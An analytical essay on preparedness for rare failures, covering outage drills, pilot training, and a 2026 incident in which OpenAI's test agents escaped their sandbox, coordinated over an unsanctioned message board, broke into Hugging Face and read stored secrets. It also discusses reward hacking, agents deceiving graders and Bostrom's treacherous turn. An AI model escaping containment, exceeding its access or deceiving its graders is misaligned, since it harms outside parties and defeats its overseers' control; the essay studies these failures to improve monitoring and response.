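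Meta redirected users to other data centres, so most people noticed only a short interruption. It then used Belljar, a set of tools that can start basic programs when the normal system is down, to run a temporary copy with the bad code switched off. Meta had built and tested this procedure in advance, and Lopreiato and colleagues think the incident would otherwise have been substantially worse. They don't give recovery times or compare the response with that of an unprepared team.

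Meta requires its teams to practise recovery with Belljar regularly because major outages are so uncommon that engineers seldom use the recovery tools. This lack of practice can make them less able to use the tools correctly under stress.

### Incident command and acting before the cause is known

Engineers absorbed in a repair may not notice that their theory no longer fits the evidence or that a colleague's work conflicts with theirs. Google and other companies use a system adapted from the emergency services, in which an incident commander coordinates the response while others diagnose and repair the fault. Google's *Managing Incidents* recommends a shared document that records the current state of the incident, and a clear handover when the commander's working day ends. The team that runs Google Docs keeps its incident document in a different product, in case Docs has failed.

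Google did not always take that precaution. In February 2017, a login fault signed 350 million users out of their devices and services, and recovery took about 12 hours. Teams had expected to manage the incident through Google Hangouts and Google Meet, which relied on the same logins, according to Walcer, Guliani and colleagues in *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*. The paper recommends having backup channels and testing them.

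Google's *Incident Response* includes the rule "Declare incidents early and often". *Being On-Call* recommends starting a formal response when the problem involves several teams or when, after some investigation, nobody can put an upper limit on how long it will last. An engineer can apply both conditions without knowing the cause, just as a nuclear plant operator can follow a symptom-based procedure without knowing it.

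An ambitious reliability target leaves engineers little time to pursue a wrong diagnosis. In *The Calculus of Service Availability*, Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues (2017) give the example of a service with a 99.99 percent target, which allows 53 minutes of downtime a year. They set aside 26 minutes for failures in other services it depends on, leaving 27. They expect one complete outage a year and three that each affect a fifth of the service, equivalent to 1.6 complete outages, so the 27 minutes allow about 17 for each complete outage. Detecting the fault takes two minutes and getting an engineer to look at it takes five, which leaves ten to fix it. By comparison, Cloudflare's engineers needed more than two hours to find the cause of their November 2025 outage.

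Treynor and colleagues therefore recommend always having a remedy that does not require deep investigation. A company might, for example, undo every change made in the previous hour if errors stay high for ten minutes. At Cloudflare, the change that led to the outage came 23 minutes before customers saw errors. Reversing it might have restored the service while engineers were still debating whether they were under attack.

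Netflix's engineers make hundreds of changes a day, and reversing many at once can itself do damage. Walcer and colleagues describe a 15-minute YouTube outage in 2016 during which engineers tried a risky way of shedding load. This set off a chain of further failures without fixing the fault. Walcer and colleagues concluded that staff should test such remedies before an emergency, both to check that they work and to learn how to use them.

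An incident commander may also help when engineers settle too quickly on an outside cause. Google observes that if three alerts in a week came from another team's infrastructure, an engineer will be tempted to blame it for a fourth. This is external attribution, but it comes from recent failures elsewhere and doesn't require a long record of success. Someone who is not doing the diagnosis may find it easier to ask what else could explain the alert. This is a reasonable hope but not a certainty, since Cloudflare started an incident call early and still had a long search.

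### Pilots and unexpected emergencies

Better evidence about rehearsal comes from airline pilots, who regularly practise emergencies in simulators. In a study published in 2013, Steve Casner, a psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator. According to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), all 18 responded correctly to emergencies presented as they were in training, but they often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies arose differently from the usual drill.

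The pilots knew the right response, since they had just given it, so they struggled either to recognise when to use it or to stay calm enough to do so. Geven argued that people must learn to recognise an emergency in its many forms, and that standard drills don't teach this. This fits the step in the argument where people misread the signs of a failure. However, the unfamiliar versions may also have been harder in other ways, and the comparison does not show how pilots with no emergency training would have done.

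Research on pilots suggests that thinking skills need more practice than manual ones. Casner (2014) found in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* that pilots who used automation kept their ability to scan instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well. How well they kept the thinking skills needed for manual flying seemed to depend on how actively they had supervised the automation. These findings partly contradict Bainbridge's concern about manual control but support her concern about diagnosis.

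An experiment published in 2018 tested whether less predictable practice would help. Researchers at Delft University of Technology and TNO, a Dutch research organisation, had 20 airline pilots fly a simulated light aircraft unfamiliar to most of them. They divided the pilots into two groups of ten, largely at random. Both groups made 14 practice runs with a failed engine or rudder, for about 30 minutes of flying in all.

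Pilots in one group knew in advance what would fail and how to respond, and they repeated the same failure several times before moving on. Pilots in the other group knew only that something would go wrong, and they got an explanation after the first run of each pair. For this second group, the researchers mixed the failures and varied the timing, the wind and the side of the aircraft affected. These pilots took longer to identify the failures during practice.

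All the pilots then took off from a new airport with a line of trees beyond the runway. The right engine gradually lost power, the left one faltered briefly, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four of the pilots with predictable practice lost control of the aircraft. If the kind of practice had made no difference, the varied group would have had nine or more of the eleven runway landings by chance only about three times in 1,000.

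The benefit of varied practice came from better handling of the aircraft, with no clear sign of faster diagnosis. Pilots who had it took an average of 22 seconds to name the engine failure, compared with about 20 for the others. They named the rudder failure sooner, after 11 seconds compared with 24, but only 12 of the 20 pilots named it correctly, so the difference could easily be due to chance. They also rated the events as easier to understand and used the throttle more effectively. This suggests that rehearsal can reduce the harm from a failure even when it does not speed up diagnosis.

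The benefit of varied practice also seemed limited to new combinations of familiar failures. In another test, the airspeed indicator gradually began to read too low, a fault neither group had practised, and the two groups did about equally well, though the experiment was too small to rule out a difference. The tests followed soon after the practice, so they do not show how long the benefit lasts.

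The pilots who did better in the test had looked worse in practice, so a smooth drill can be a misleading sign of readiness. A Belljar drill has a similar weakness if engineers know beforehand that they will need Belljar. It teaches them to use the tool but not to recognise when they need it, which they must do first in a real incident. Amazon's and Google's exercises are closer to the varied training because staff do not know what will fail.

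### What rehearsal costs and what it cannot test

DiRT takes hundreds of people several days, and it has caused accidental outages and lost revenue. The money that practice saves each year can be estimated as

outages per year × hours saved per outage × cost of an hour

Suppose a company has one major outage every five years, each hour costs it $10 million, and practice would shorten the outage from six hours to three. Practice then saves an average of $6 million a year, so a yearly drill that costs $4 million is worthwhile. If the company becomes reliable enough to have such an outage only once in 20 years, staff lose real experience that drills could replace, but practice now saves only $1.5 million a year and the same drill loses money. The managers in Gan and Gan's model bought less practice for the same reason.

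Reliability can also weaken the political case for failure exercises. Robbins found that Amazon's executives were receptive partly because the company had recently had a few big outages. He expected exercises to be harder to sell at a company that had gone a while without an outage, because complacency builds, and advised supporters there to use any failure to argue for a small trial.

Frequent drills can lead people to mistake a real failure for a test. If Google stages a Chubby outage every quarter and a real one happens every five years, about 95 percent of outages are planned. An engineer who assumes the service will be back in a few minutes will usually be right, but will react slowly to the real failure. Google's testers label their alerts to avoid this confusion, but one exercise shut down the facility that ran the paging system. When the testers ended the exercise, thousands of delayed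 alerts arrived at once, and nobody could tell which were real.

Nearly all the evidence from computing comes from the companies that run the exercises. Krishnan has reported that problems which caused serious failures in one exercise gave no trouble two or three years later, but engineers had repaired the systems in between, so this does not show that people had become better at responding. The rise from one person to more than 100 who could find Google's emergency plan is better evidence that people had changed, though finding a plan is only the start of a recovery. Real disasters also differ from invented ones. Krishnan told Network Computing that Hurricane Sandy, which hit the American east coast in 2012, had "corrected a lot of our assumptions".

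Google also lets a service skip a DiRT test that its owners know it would fail. This avoids a pointless outage, but the staff of the weakest services then get no practice recovering them. Testers can first try a new exercise on an isolated copy of the live system, though *Weathering the Unexpected* notes that such copies may be set up quite differently.

Planned outages suit Chubby because a few minutes without it do limited harm and Google can switch it back on. Treynor and colleagues advise that services should aim for slightly less than perfect reliability, but they exempt pacemakers and antilock brakes. Nobody can drain a working reactor to see how its crew responds, so operators of such systems have to rehearse on simulators or test one safeguard at a time with nobody at risk, as the Yakima hospital's physicist did with the refitted Therac-25. Testing safeguards separately can miss a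 fault that appears only when several fail together.

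## OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026: warnings that did not stop a test

AI companies also try to run dangerous tests without putting anyone at risk. They put a new model in a sandbox, a sealed test environment meant to cut it off from the internet and the company's other systems. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models for hacking ability when they left their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. People at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble three times in the previous seven weeks. After the break-in ended, they took a week to discover that their own models were responsible.

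### From late May to 21 July

The table is based on the postmortem OpenAI published on 26 August. Times are in UTC. An agent here is one copy of a model working on a task.

| Date | What people at OpenAI saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team noticed an agent using an unsanctioned message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not learn of the board |
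| 27 June | A monitoring tool reported suspicious activity, which responders traced to a hacking test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | A software service that the tests relied on had failed the night before, and responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it | Took the service offline, rebuilt it and reported a flaw to its supplier |
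| 7 July | The repairs were in place | Restarted the tests |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had disclosed an attack the day before | Asked, as a customer, whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | The monitoring tool reported unusual activity at 12:03 | Began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | Hugging Face's records matched evidence from OpenAI's own investigation | Traced the attack to OpenAI's models, and said so publicly the next day |

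Agents regained unauthorised internet access just after midnight on 8 July, within about a day of the restart. The break-in at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. The responders had fixed a real flaw in another company's software, but the leaders in charge did not know that agents in separate tests were sharing what they learned. The leaders therefore had little reason to expect the agents to find another way out so soon.

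Stopping the test on 27 June might not have prevented the break-in either. OpenAI did halt its hacking tests on 5 July, but gained only a few days. Staff would have had to keep the tests halted until they understood what the agents were doing as well as which flaw they had used. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says that the company first understood the incident mainly as a security issue. It only later saw the cause as misalignment, meaning that the models were pursuing their tasks in ways their developers had not intended.

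OpenAI's postmortem says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its blog post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says they "should" have. The post also admits that weaknesses in how staff responded to early signs and passed them on contributed to the incident.

### A sandbox with a short and poor record

Trust in the sandbox would explain why OpenAI had so little protection behind it. For its customers, the company adds filters that block dangerous requests and offers a second model that reviews risky actions. It left both off in the hacking tests so that it could measure the models' full abilities. OpenAI had also built monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. These covered many large training runs and most of the company's internal coding, but not these tests. Using them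 would not have interfered with the measurement, because a monitor that only alerts staff does not affect how well a model performs.

OpenAI says it had "tested and validated this sandbox". It also says that its controls reflected its understanding of the threat at the time and that some tasks needed limited access to outside software. These statements suggest that people expected the sandbox to hold, though OpenAI wrote them after the event.

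But success-induced unpreparedness requires a long period without failure, and OpenAI had not had one. Staff knew of unauthorised internet access more than six weeks before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) refers readers to a separate article on AI agents' history of escaping tests, so the possibility was not new to the industry.

As with the London Underground's fires, the record looks better if one counts only harm to outsiders. But a company's record of outside harm can be clean partly because nobody has looked for any. According to the postmortem, OpenAI's agents had already made unauthorised changes on Hugging Face's site on 26 May while doing unrelated work.

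Even a long record without escapes would have been weak evidence about OpenAI's newest models. If a sandbox had held through 3,000 runs with earlier models, the rule of three would put the chance of an escape by a similar model at no more than about 0.1 percent per run. But those runs would not have tested the sandbox against a model that could find flaws the earlier ones could not. AI companies replace their models every few months, so they seldom have time to build a relevant record.

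### An alert from a test that resembles an attack

Habituation fits the record better than trust built on success. OpenAI calls its work against reward hacking, in which a model earns credit for a task by cheating, "a constant effort". It had patched most of the cheats it had observed. People who deal with cheating all the time may well see another instance as routine. None of the earlier violations had caused outside harm that they knew of, so this looks like normalisation of deviance.

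The 27 June alert was also hard to interpret because it came from a hacking test. The monitoring tool had detected a port sweep, in which a program checks many possible entry points on a network. This is a strong sign of an intruder on an office network, but during a hacking test it may only show that the model is doing what the testers asked.

Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose the odds of a serious breach are 1 to 100 before an alert for a port sweep. If a port sweep is 100 times as likely during a breach as on an ordinary day, the alert raises the probability of a breach to 50 percent. But if half of all well-behaved hacking tests include a port sweep, then during a test a sweep is at most twice as likely with a breach as without one, and the alert raises the probability to only about 2 percent. An experienced responder might reasonably worry less on learning that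 the activity came from a test.

But the responders also found that agents were using an improvised message board and a shared service to move through the network. Neither should happen when a sandbox isolates each agent, so these findings were much stronger evidence of a breach than the port sweep was. The on-call staff still advised that the run could continue.

OpenAI has not published the staff's reasons for not stopping the test. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critical commentary, criticizes the company's report for containing essentially no reasoning from employees and argues that OpenAI treats the problem as mostly prosaic. The staff may have been used to such behaviour, assumed that the outer barriers would hold, or doubted that they had the authority to stop an expensive test. OpenAI has since promised to clarify who can stop a run, which suggests that this was uncertain.

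Habituation also has a weakness as an explanation, because the team that noticed the message board in May and the staff on call in June may have been different people. If so, each group may have seen only one violation of this kind and had no time to get used to them. A habit of tolerating cheating could still have spread through the company, but evidence for that would have to come from earlier alerts and what people decided about them.

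### Warnings that did not reach leaders, and some that did

OpenAI's explanation is mostly that the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July lacked information. According to the company, they were unaware of the message board and of how much the communication between agents mattered. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* is harsher, saying the company "knew in late May" that models were reaching the open internet, though one team knew this, not the leaders. The leaders approved or allowed a restart without information that some of their colleagues had had for nearly six weeks.

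The gap on 27 June is harder to excuse, because the people who traced the activity to the message board were on call to respond to incidents. Eight days later, the leaders of incident response still did not have that finding. Doubts in Fukushima Daiichi's control room also did not reach its emergency centre, but that was during a blackout. OpenAI's staff had working communications and more than a week, and lacked only a rule requiring someone to pass the finding on.

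This explanation doesn't cover every warning. In The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), Frenkel, Volz and Freedman report that two employees emailed top executives months before the break-in because they worried that nobody was adequately monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) traces internal complaints about security practices back to before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022.

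A spokesperson for OpenAI told The New York Times that the company takes every safety report seriously and has channels for raising concerns. The emails seem to have been about monitoring in general, so the executives may not have known about the unauthorised activity. But they had received a warning about the weakness that later delayed its discovery. OpenAI had chain-of-thought monitors but was not running them on these tests.

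The release schedule is enough to explain the executives' reply, even without a long record of success. A manager can think an escape quite possible and still decide that a delay would cost too much, as the managers in Gan and Gan's model do when they cut back on practice. Confidence may also have contributed, since someone who expects a disaster next month cares less about a deadline. But employees had been objecting for years, so not everyone believed the safeguards were good enough. The nuclear industry also had doubters before Three Mile Island.

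### A customer's question to Hugging Face

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask what the attack had done to OpenAI's data, believing it might be a victim. This resembles external attribution, because OpenAI treated the attack as somebody else's when its own models had carried it out. But a customer would naturally ask that question. OpenAI had no unexplained fault of its own that day, and it has not said whether anyone considered its models as a cause.

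Few customers would have had reason to suspect themselves. Suppose the odds that any one customer's software was responsible were 1 to 10,000. OpenAI was running hacking tests at the time of the attack, its agents had reached the internet without permission, and it had just found a serious compromise in the test environment. If this combination of events were 500 times as likely at the company responsible as at any other customer, the odds would rise to 1 to 20, a probability of about 5 percent. That would easily justify an hour's search of the test records for connections to Hugging Face. But making that calculation required combining facts that different teams held.

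The alert on 19 July came from agents' activity inside OpenAI's own network, and at first staff saw no link with Hugging Face. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials, the passwords and keys that give access to accounts. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, describes how OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke them and learned that it already had. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own records, which quickly established that the two companies were investigating the same incident. By then, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

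The late diagnosis probably did little further damage at Hugging Face, where the break-in had ended on 13 July. It did more harm at OpenAI, where agents went on attacking internal systems and gained administrator control of part of the research infrastructure on 19 July. If someone had realised on 17 July that the attack was connected with the tests, OpenAI could have stopped the tests two days earlier.

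Staff began stopping the tests five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. This is fairly good evidence that delay adds to the harm, because the times come from computer records and the damage increased while people were investigating.

### Anthropic's disclosures

OpenAI's announcement prompted questions about other companies' tests. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during hacking tests. Axios noted that Meta had made a similar admission. The New York Times reported that Google had too, and that the companies had not known about the intrusions at the time.

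Anthropic published its first disclosure nine days after OpenAI took responsibility, which suggests that OpenAI's case prompted it to re-examine its own tests. The disclosure dates do not show how long each intrusion went unnoticed, which would require knowing when it happened and when staff first recognised it. If Anthropic found an intrusion only by searching old records, its staff had no chance to respond at the time, however well trained they were.

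Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes a different kind of mistake from OpenAI's. The testers told the models they were in a simulation but had mistakenly left the environment connected to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

To the people running a test, an open connection can look the same as a closed one until a model uses it. Each run without an incident may then make them more confident in a barrier that does not exist. This is closer to success-induced unpreparedness than OpenAI's case is, because OpenAI's staff had seen several violations. But haste or carelessness could also explain why nobody checked the connection. Whatever the reason, a program that tried to reach an outside address before every test would have exposed the mistake.

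### Bostrom's forecast of a reassuring record

The philosopher Nick Bostrom anticipated a version of the argument about success in *Superintelligence* (2014). In his scenario, AI systems spread through transport, industry and the armed forces, with occasional accidents. Engineers respond by making the systems smarter, accidents become rarer, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Those who predicted catastrophe have been wrong so often that they look foolish, while whole industries and careers come to depend on further progress. Developers then test a much more capable system in a sandbox, and it behaves well.

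Bostrom argued that this last result may be worthless. A sufficiently intelligent system with harmful aims will behave well while it is weak because doing so gets it released. It will act on those aims only once nobody can stop it, a change he called the treacherous turn. Greater intelligence could therefore make AI safer up to some point and more dangerous beyond it.

Bayes' rule shows how this differs from ordinary overconfidence. Suppose the odds that a model has hidden harmful aims are 1 to 10. If such a model behaves just as well in tests as a harmless one, the likelihood ratio of a good result is 1, so after 1,000 good results the odds are still 1 to 10. An observer who treated the tests as independent trials would conclude from the rule of three that the model misbehaves at most 0.3 percent of the time. A long clean record is at least weak evidence that a valve is reliable, but it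 may be no evidence that a system is safe if the system can recognise a test.

Events in 2026 only partly followed this forecast. OpenAI's models misbehaved repeatedly in training and testing. They tried to deceive the automated graders, but the company found little evidence that they had tried to deceive human reviewers. Staff had visible warnings, unlike the people in Bostrom's scenario. His account of commercial momentum fits better, given what the executives reportedly told the two employees about the release schedule. The forecast may still apply to later models. If training removes the visible cheating without changing the aims behind it, staff will see a cleaner record and have less reason to worry.

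Critics in 2026 focused on what happens when prevention fails. In *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) argue that nobody responsible for advanced AI, including the companies, is prepared for what already exists. Axios reported in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that researchers who studied the incident said better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. If the researchers are right, a safety policy that mainly describes how to contain a model leaves out instructions that staff will eventually need.

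OpenAI had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, but it began adding a procedure for misaligned models only after the break-in. Until then, an employee who saw agents cooperating without permission had to decide whether this was a security matter, a research matter or another case of cheating. OpenAI may have lacked a procedure because it wrongly believed containment would work, because the problem was new, or both. It describes this as the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an unauthorised attack.

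### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

OpenAI has since begun to put its responses to safety, security and alignment problems under one set of rules. The rules will specify which kinds of behaviour staff must report, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve a restart. The company now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in, whenever it uses tools in a test or in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error).

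The most important change concerns severe alerts, which now page staff at any hour. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. This is in effect a symptom-based procedure. If the rule had applied on 19 July and the first alert had counted as severe, staff would have paused the tests by about 12:33, about two hours before the agents read the stored secrets at 14:43.

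On 27 June, the on-call staff asked, in effect, whether the activity was bad enough to justify stopping. The new rule would instead have required them to show that the alert was false, and their own investigation had just found that it was real. But someone must still classify an alert as severe, and people who are used to a certain kind of violation may rate its severity too low.

Pausing by default also delays testing. Suppose a laboratory gets 100 severe alerts a year, of which five are real, and its staff can dismiss 60 of the 95 false ones within half an hour. They then pause testing 40 times, 35 of them needlessly. At six hours a pause, false alarms stop testing for 210 hours a year. A company might readily accept that delay just after a break-in but resent it after two years without one. Responders who have handled dozens of false alarms may also start dismissing alerts too readily,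 much as programmers who approve nearly all of an agent's requests may start approving them too readily.

According to OpenAI, the monitoring system it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. This estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI used its knowledge of the incident to make the monitors in its review better at finding such behaviour, and the system now in use may have benefited from that work. An earlier alert would have helped only if people had acted on it, and they had already received one on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in.

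OpenAI also had difficulty stopping everything. Its staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind the attack, but found another version still running on 29 July. The company is building tools to halt all tests of a given type at once, and plans to make tests stop automatically if nobody answers a page. It will also regularly probe its technical controls. Its published plan does not include drills for the responders, although they will have to judge unfamiliar behaviour within half an hour in the middle of the night. Cloudflare, by comparison, had staff rehearse its emergency access after its 2025 outages.

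OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company said these measures were part of a broader tightening of standards as models improve, and not only a reaction to the break-in.

### Reporting deadlines and outside investigators

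Deadlines for reporting incidents apply only after a company discovers them. A California law passed in 2025 gave AI developers 15 days from discovery to report certain critical incidents to the state. OpenAI went public one day after tracing the attack to its models, so such a deadline would not have made it disclose sooner. By then, eight weeks had passed since its staff first noticed agents on the internet. A deadline that ran from the first confirmed sandbox breach would have applied much earlier, but it would also have produced many reports of violations that harmed nobody. Those reports could have helped other laboratories recognise the pattern, much as the warnings INPO circulates help nuclear plants.

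METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, and it took part in one here. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra came from METR, and Greenblatt from Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of agents at work, including the agents' raw reasoning. METR called this "an excellent precedent" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

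The precedent is narrow. OpenAI asked for a study of how the agents behaved from 26 June to 13 July. Those dates exclude the team's discovery in late May and the days in which OpenAI traced the attack to itself. The decision of 27 June falls within them, but a study of the agents' reasoning could not establish why people let the test continue. The Kemeny Commission, by contrast, could question the people who had made the decisions.

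Public authorities may obtain that kind of evidence. Axios reported that by late August Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI and other states had asked it to preserve internal documents. Messages written on 27 June would be far better evidence of what the on-call staff believed than anything they recall now. But legal action also gives a company reason to publish less about its employees' decisions. AECL had the same reason after a patient in Georgia sued.

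## Whether success is the cause: rocket launches, alert organisations and hindsight

Even a complete set of OpenAI's internal messages would describe only one failure, and one that became public. Operators at Davis-Besse closed the stuck valve fairly quickly, and the NRC mentioned the incident only in a routine monthly report, while the same fault at Three Mile Island led to a presidential commission. People who study accidents therefore read a lot about failures that were handled badly and very little about the rest, which makes it hard to tell whether a long clean record affected the response.

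### Failures that nobody investigates

Suppose 1,000 organisations run similar plants, and 900 of them have gone at least ten years without a serious failure.

| | Long clean record | Short clean record |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 900 | 100 |
| Failures this year | 18 | 10 |
| Failures handled quickly, with little harm | 9 | 5 |
| Failures handled slowly, ending in disaster | 9 | 5 |

The organisations with long clean records had failures at a rate of 2 percent, compared with 10 percent for the others, and both groups handled half their failures slowly. Success did no harm here, but someone who read only the investigators' reports on the 14 disasters might conclude that it is dangerous, because nine of those disasters followed a long clean record. The reader can avoid this mistake only by also counting the failures that ended well. If the organisations with long records had handled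 14 of their 18 failures slowly, the argument that success slows the response would have some support, although chance could still produce a difference that size in so few failures.

Rare disasters also tend to follow long quiet periods simply because they are rare. If a plant has a 1 percent chance of an accident every year, whatever its history, about 90 percent of accidents at such plants (0.99^10) would come after at least ten years without one, even though those years did not make an accident more likely.

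Bias could also run in the other direction. Good management produces long clean records and probably better responses when something breaks, so it could hide real harm caused by success. Researchers can reduce both problems by following the same organisations over time and including every attempt, successful or not. Rocket launches suit this method because they are hard to conceal and their results are usually clear.

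### What launch organisations learned from failure

Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, compared how much organisations that launch rockets into orbit learned from their successes and from their failures. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, they used more than 4,600 launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, of which 426 failed. They used logistic regression to relate the odds of a launch failing to the organisation's earlier successes and failures. Organisations with past failures were less likely to fail later than those with none on record. In a University of Colorado Denver news release, *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), Madsen and Desai said they had found little significant learning from success, but did not rule it out in other settings.

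The model also included a rate at which old experience loses its value. After a year, organisations kept an estimated 89 percent of their knowledge from failures but only 34 percent of their knowledge from successes. At those rates, about 70 percent of the knowledge from a failure would remain after three years, and about 4 percent of the knowledge from a success. "Knowledge" here means the effect of past launches on the odds that the next one succeeds, which the researchers inferred from launch results without testing what staff remembered.

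Desai illustrated the difference with two shuttle flights. In 2002 a piece of insulation broke off during the launch of *Atlantis* and damaged a booster, but the mission succeeded and NASA did little to follow up. After insulation led to the loss of *Columbia* the next year, investigators went through 30,000 documents, interviewed more than 200 people and recommended 29 changes. Dahlin, Chuang and Roulet (2018), in *Opportunity, motivation and ability to learn from failures and errors*, would call the *Atlantis* flight a spurious success, a good result from a faulty process. The flight gave a visible warning, so it illustrates normalisation of deviance better than it illustrates a lack of experience with failure.

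The launch data are limited evidence about unpreparedness for two reasons. About one launch in eleven failed, so these organisations seldom had anything like the quiet decades before the accident at Fukushima Daiichi. Madsen and Desai also measured whether the next rocket failed, not how well people coped when it did, so their result bears only on Starbuck and Milliken's claim that success makes failure more likely.

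Even on that narrower point, other evidence is more favourable to experience. The Aerospace Corporation examined more than 800 American and European missions and found that launch vehicle families become more reliable with experience, because engineers find and correct defects. Most of that experience consists of successful flights. Dahlin and colleagues report that the risk of dying in a car accident fell by half over 25 years and the risk of train accidents by 70 percent, so entire industries can keep improving while failures become rarer. They also judge that studies of success and failure together have been inconclusive.

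### Apparent learning in random data

The most serious problem with the launch study may be its method. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, showed that regressions of this general type can produce evidence of learning when no learning has occurred. An invented series of eight launches shows why.

| Launch | Earlier successes | Earlier failures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
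| 1 | 0 | 0 | Success |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | Success |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | Success |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | Failure |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | Success |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | Success |
| 7 | 5 | 1 | Failure |
| 8 | 5 | 2 | Success |

Among launches with the same number of earlier failures, the one that failed must have the most successes behind it, because a failure raises the count of earlier failures and so ends the group. A regression that compares launches within these groups will therefore associate accumulated success with failure, even if a coin toss decided every result. The overall failure rate isn't rising, so the regression offsets this association with an estimate that each earlier failure makes later ones less likely.

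Bennett and Snyder created 1,000 random datasets, each with 1,000 attempts and a constant 1 percent chance of failure. Most of the estimated effects passed the usual test of statistical significance, even though earlier successes and failures had no effect on later attempts. A second flaw, in how that test treats cumulative totals, made the problem worse. The method is biased towards finding that organisations learn from failures and are harmed by successes, which is what anyone who distrusts success would expect.

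They then applied the standard method to American liver transplants. It suggested that centres learned from patients' deaths, but it showed an apparent effect about twice as large when deaths were assigned at random. They also used a safer method, testing only whether a death within a day of surgery affected the next transplant at the same centre. In about 111,600 transplants, the next patient's risk of dying within a day rose after such a death by about 0.7 percentage points, from a baseline of about 1.2 percent, so there was no sign that centres were learning from deaths.

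Bennett and Snyder list the launch study among those that used the standard method, but they did not rerun it, and they accept that other features of a study may weaken the bias. Madsen and Desai gave older experience less weight instead of just adding it up, which may have weakened the bias in their study. Surgeons may also have less to learn from a death than engineers have from an exploded rocket, because a very ill patient can die after a faultless operation. The figures of 89 and 34 percent are still too uncertain to support much of the argument until someone obtains them with a method that produces no effect from random data.

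Desai and Madsen's later study of the industry, *Take Your Time?* (2022), examined the timing of launches from 1957 to 2017. Organisations generally learned more when launches were closer together, but did better at a slower pace after a recent failure or when the work was new or complex. Success is therefore different from inactivity, because an organisation that launches successfully every week still gets practice, while one that launches every two years may lose it whatever the results.

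### Attention to safety after drug errors

Research on drug companies comes closer to the claim that precautions lapse in quiet years. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, developed a theory from the *Challenger* and *Columbia* accidents, then tested it on all the companies that introduced government-approved drugs in the United States from 1997 to 2004. Because the test used a different industry, the accidents behind the theory could not also confirm it.

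UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) reports that 48 of the 146 companies had a serious drug error in those years. Such an error can force a company to withdraw a drug or add a prominent warning to its label. The researchers used patent applications to gauge attention to innovation, and drug testing and articles about new clinical trials to gauge attention to safety. After a serious error, patent applications fell significantly while testing and articles increased, but both changes then faded. The data also included the 98 companies without a serious error, which a collection of accident reports would have left out.

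According to *After catastrophic failure, why don’t some organizations learn?* in Becker's Hospital Review, Polidoro attributes the decline in testing partly to success, because a company that has prevented a repeat of its error gains a false sense of security and relaxes. But he and his colleagues also list staff turnover, reorganisation, new executives and pressure from investors. Journalists and regulators also eventually turn to other matters. Any of these would reduce testing in much the same way. Some of the decline may be sensible, since a company that runs extra trials to settle a question about one drug can stop when it has the answer.

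Polidoro also said that no company in the sample managed to focus equally on safety and other goals. If attention is limited in this way, managers may cut back on safety even if they expect another error, as in Gan and Gan's model. This study, too, measures prevention effort, so it does not show whether a company in its relaxed phase would take longer to recognise that a drug was hurting people.

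Liu and Triantis, in *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on “Serious” Errors*, simulated the cycle on a computer. In their model, a serious error raises a company's attention to safety, which then fades. Knowledge slowly rises and falls with attention, and errors become more likely as knowledge falls. Simulated companies that strongly emphasised safety had fewer errors and so learned less from failure, much as Bainbridge feared for operators of good automation. The simulation adds no new data, and attention fades in it because Liu and Triantis assumed it would.

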